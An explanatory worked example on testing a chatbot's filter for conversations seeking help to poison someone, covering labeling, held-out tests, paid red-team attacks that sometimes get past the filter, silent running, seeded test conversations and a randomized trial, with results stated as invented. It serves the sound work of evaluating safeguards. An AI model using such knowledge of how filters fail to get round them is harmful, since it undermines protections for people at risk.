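Suppose a company's chatbot has a million conversations a day, and in about 100 of them somebody wants help poisoning another person. A filter flags suspicious conversations, and human reviewers decide whether to block the user.

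Before testing the filter, the company writes down what counts as dangerous and has two people label the same conversations separately. They will probably disagree about some, such as one in which a novelist asks which poisons are hard to detect. If they disagree often, the company needs to clarify its definition before it tries to improve the filter. It also decides in advance which results would stop the launch.

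The results below are invented.

| Test | Result | What the company can do next |
|---|---|---|
| 300 new dangerous conversations and 30,000 ordinary ones | No misses, 20 false alarms | Run the filter silently, expecting it to miss fewer than 1% of conversations like these and to flag fewer than 0.1% of ordinary ones |
| Eight kinds of dangerous conversation, each left out of training in turn | Catches over 90% of seven kinds, but only 40% of those in an unfamiliar language | Use the filter only for languages in its training data |
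| 500 hours of attempts by paid attackers | Five attacks succeed | Use the filter alongside other safeguards, without claiming that it stops determined people |
| A month of silent running | 750 alarms a day, about 90 of them correct | Hire enough reviewers to read 750 conversations a day |

Silent running shows how many alarms are correct but not how many dangerous conversations the filter misses. To estimate that number, reviewers have to read conversations it did not flag. If they read 30,000 and find nothing dangerous, the 3/n rule puts the share of dangerous ones below 1 in 10,000. But 1 in 10,000 is the share the company would expect with no filter. To show that the filter misses fewer than five dangerous conversations a day, reviewers would have to read about 600,000 and find none.

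The company can instead mix 300 invented dangerous conversations into the live traffic, without telling the reviewers which they are. Suppose the filter flags 297 of them, but the reviewers dismiss 60 of those as harmless. The filter has caught 99%, but the whole process has stopped only 237, or 79%. The company should delay the launch and find out why the reviewers dismissed those 60, since a better filter could raise the total by at most three.

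Once the reviewers do better, the company can run a trial. It switches on the filter and the reviews for a randomly chosen half of its users and keeps its existing safeguards for everyone. Paid testers open 200 accounts in each half and try to get dangerous help. If 60 succeed without the filter and reviews and 20 with them, the company has good evidence that the new process stops more people like the testers. Before extending the process to everyone, the company also counts the innocent users that the reviewers blocked and decides whether blocking that many is acceptable.

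The company still could not claim to have prevented any poisonings, because they are so rare that even a trial covering all its users would probably include too few to compare.
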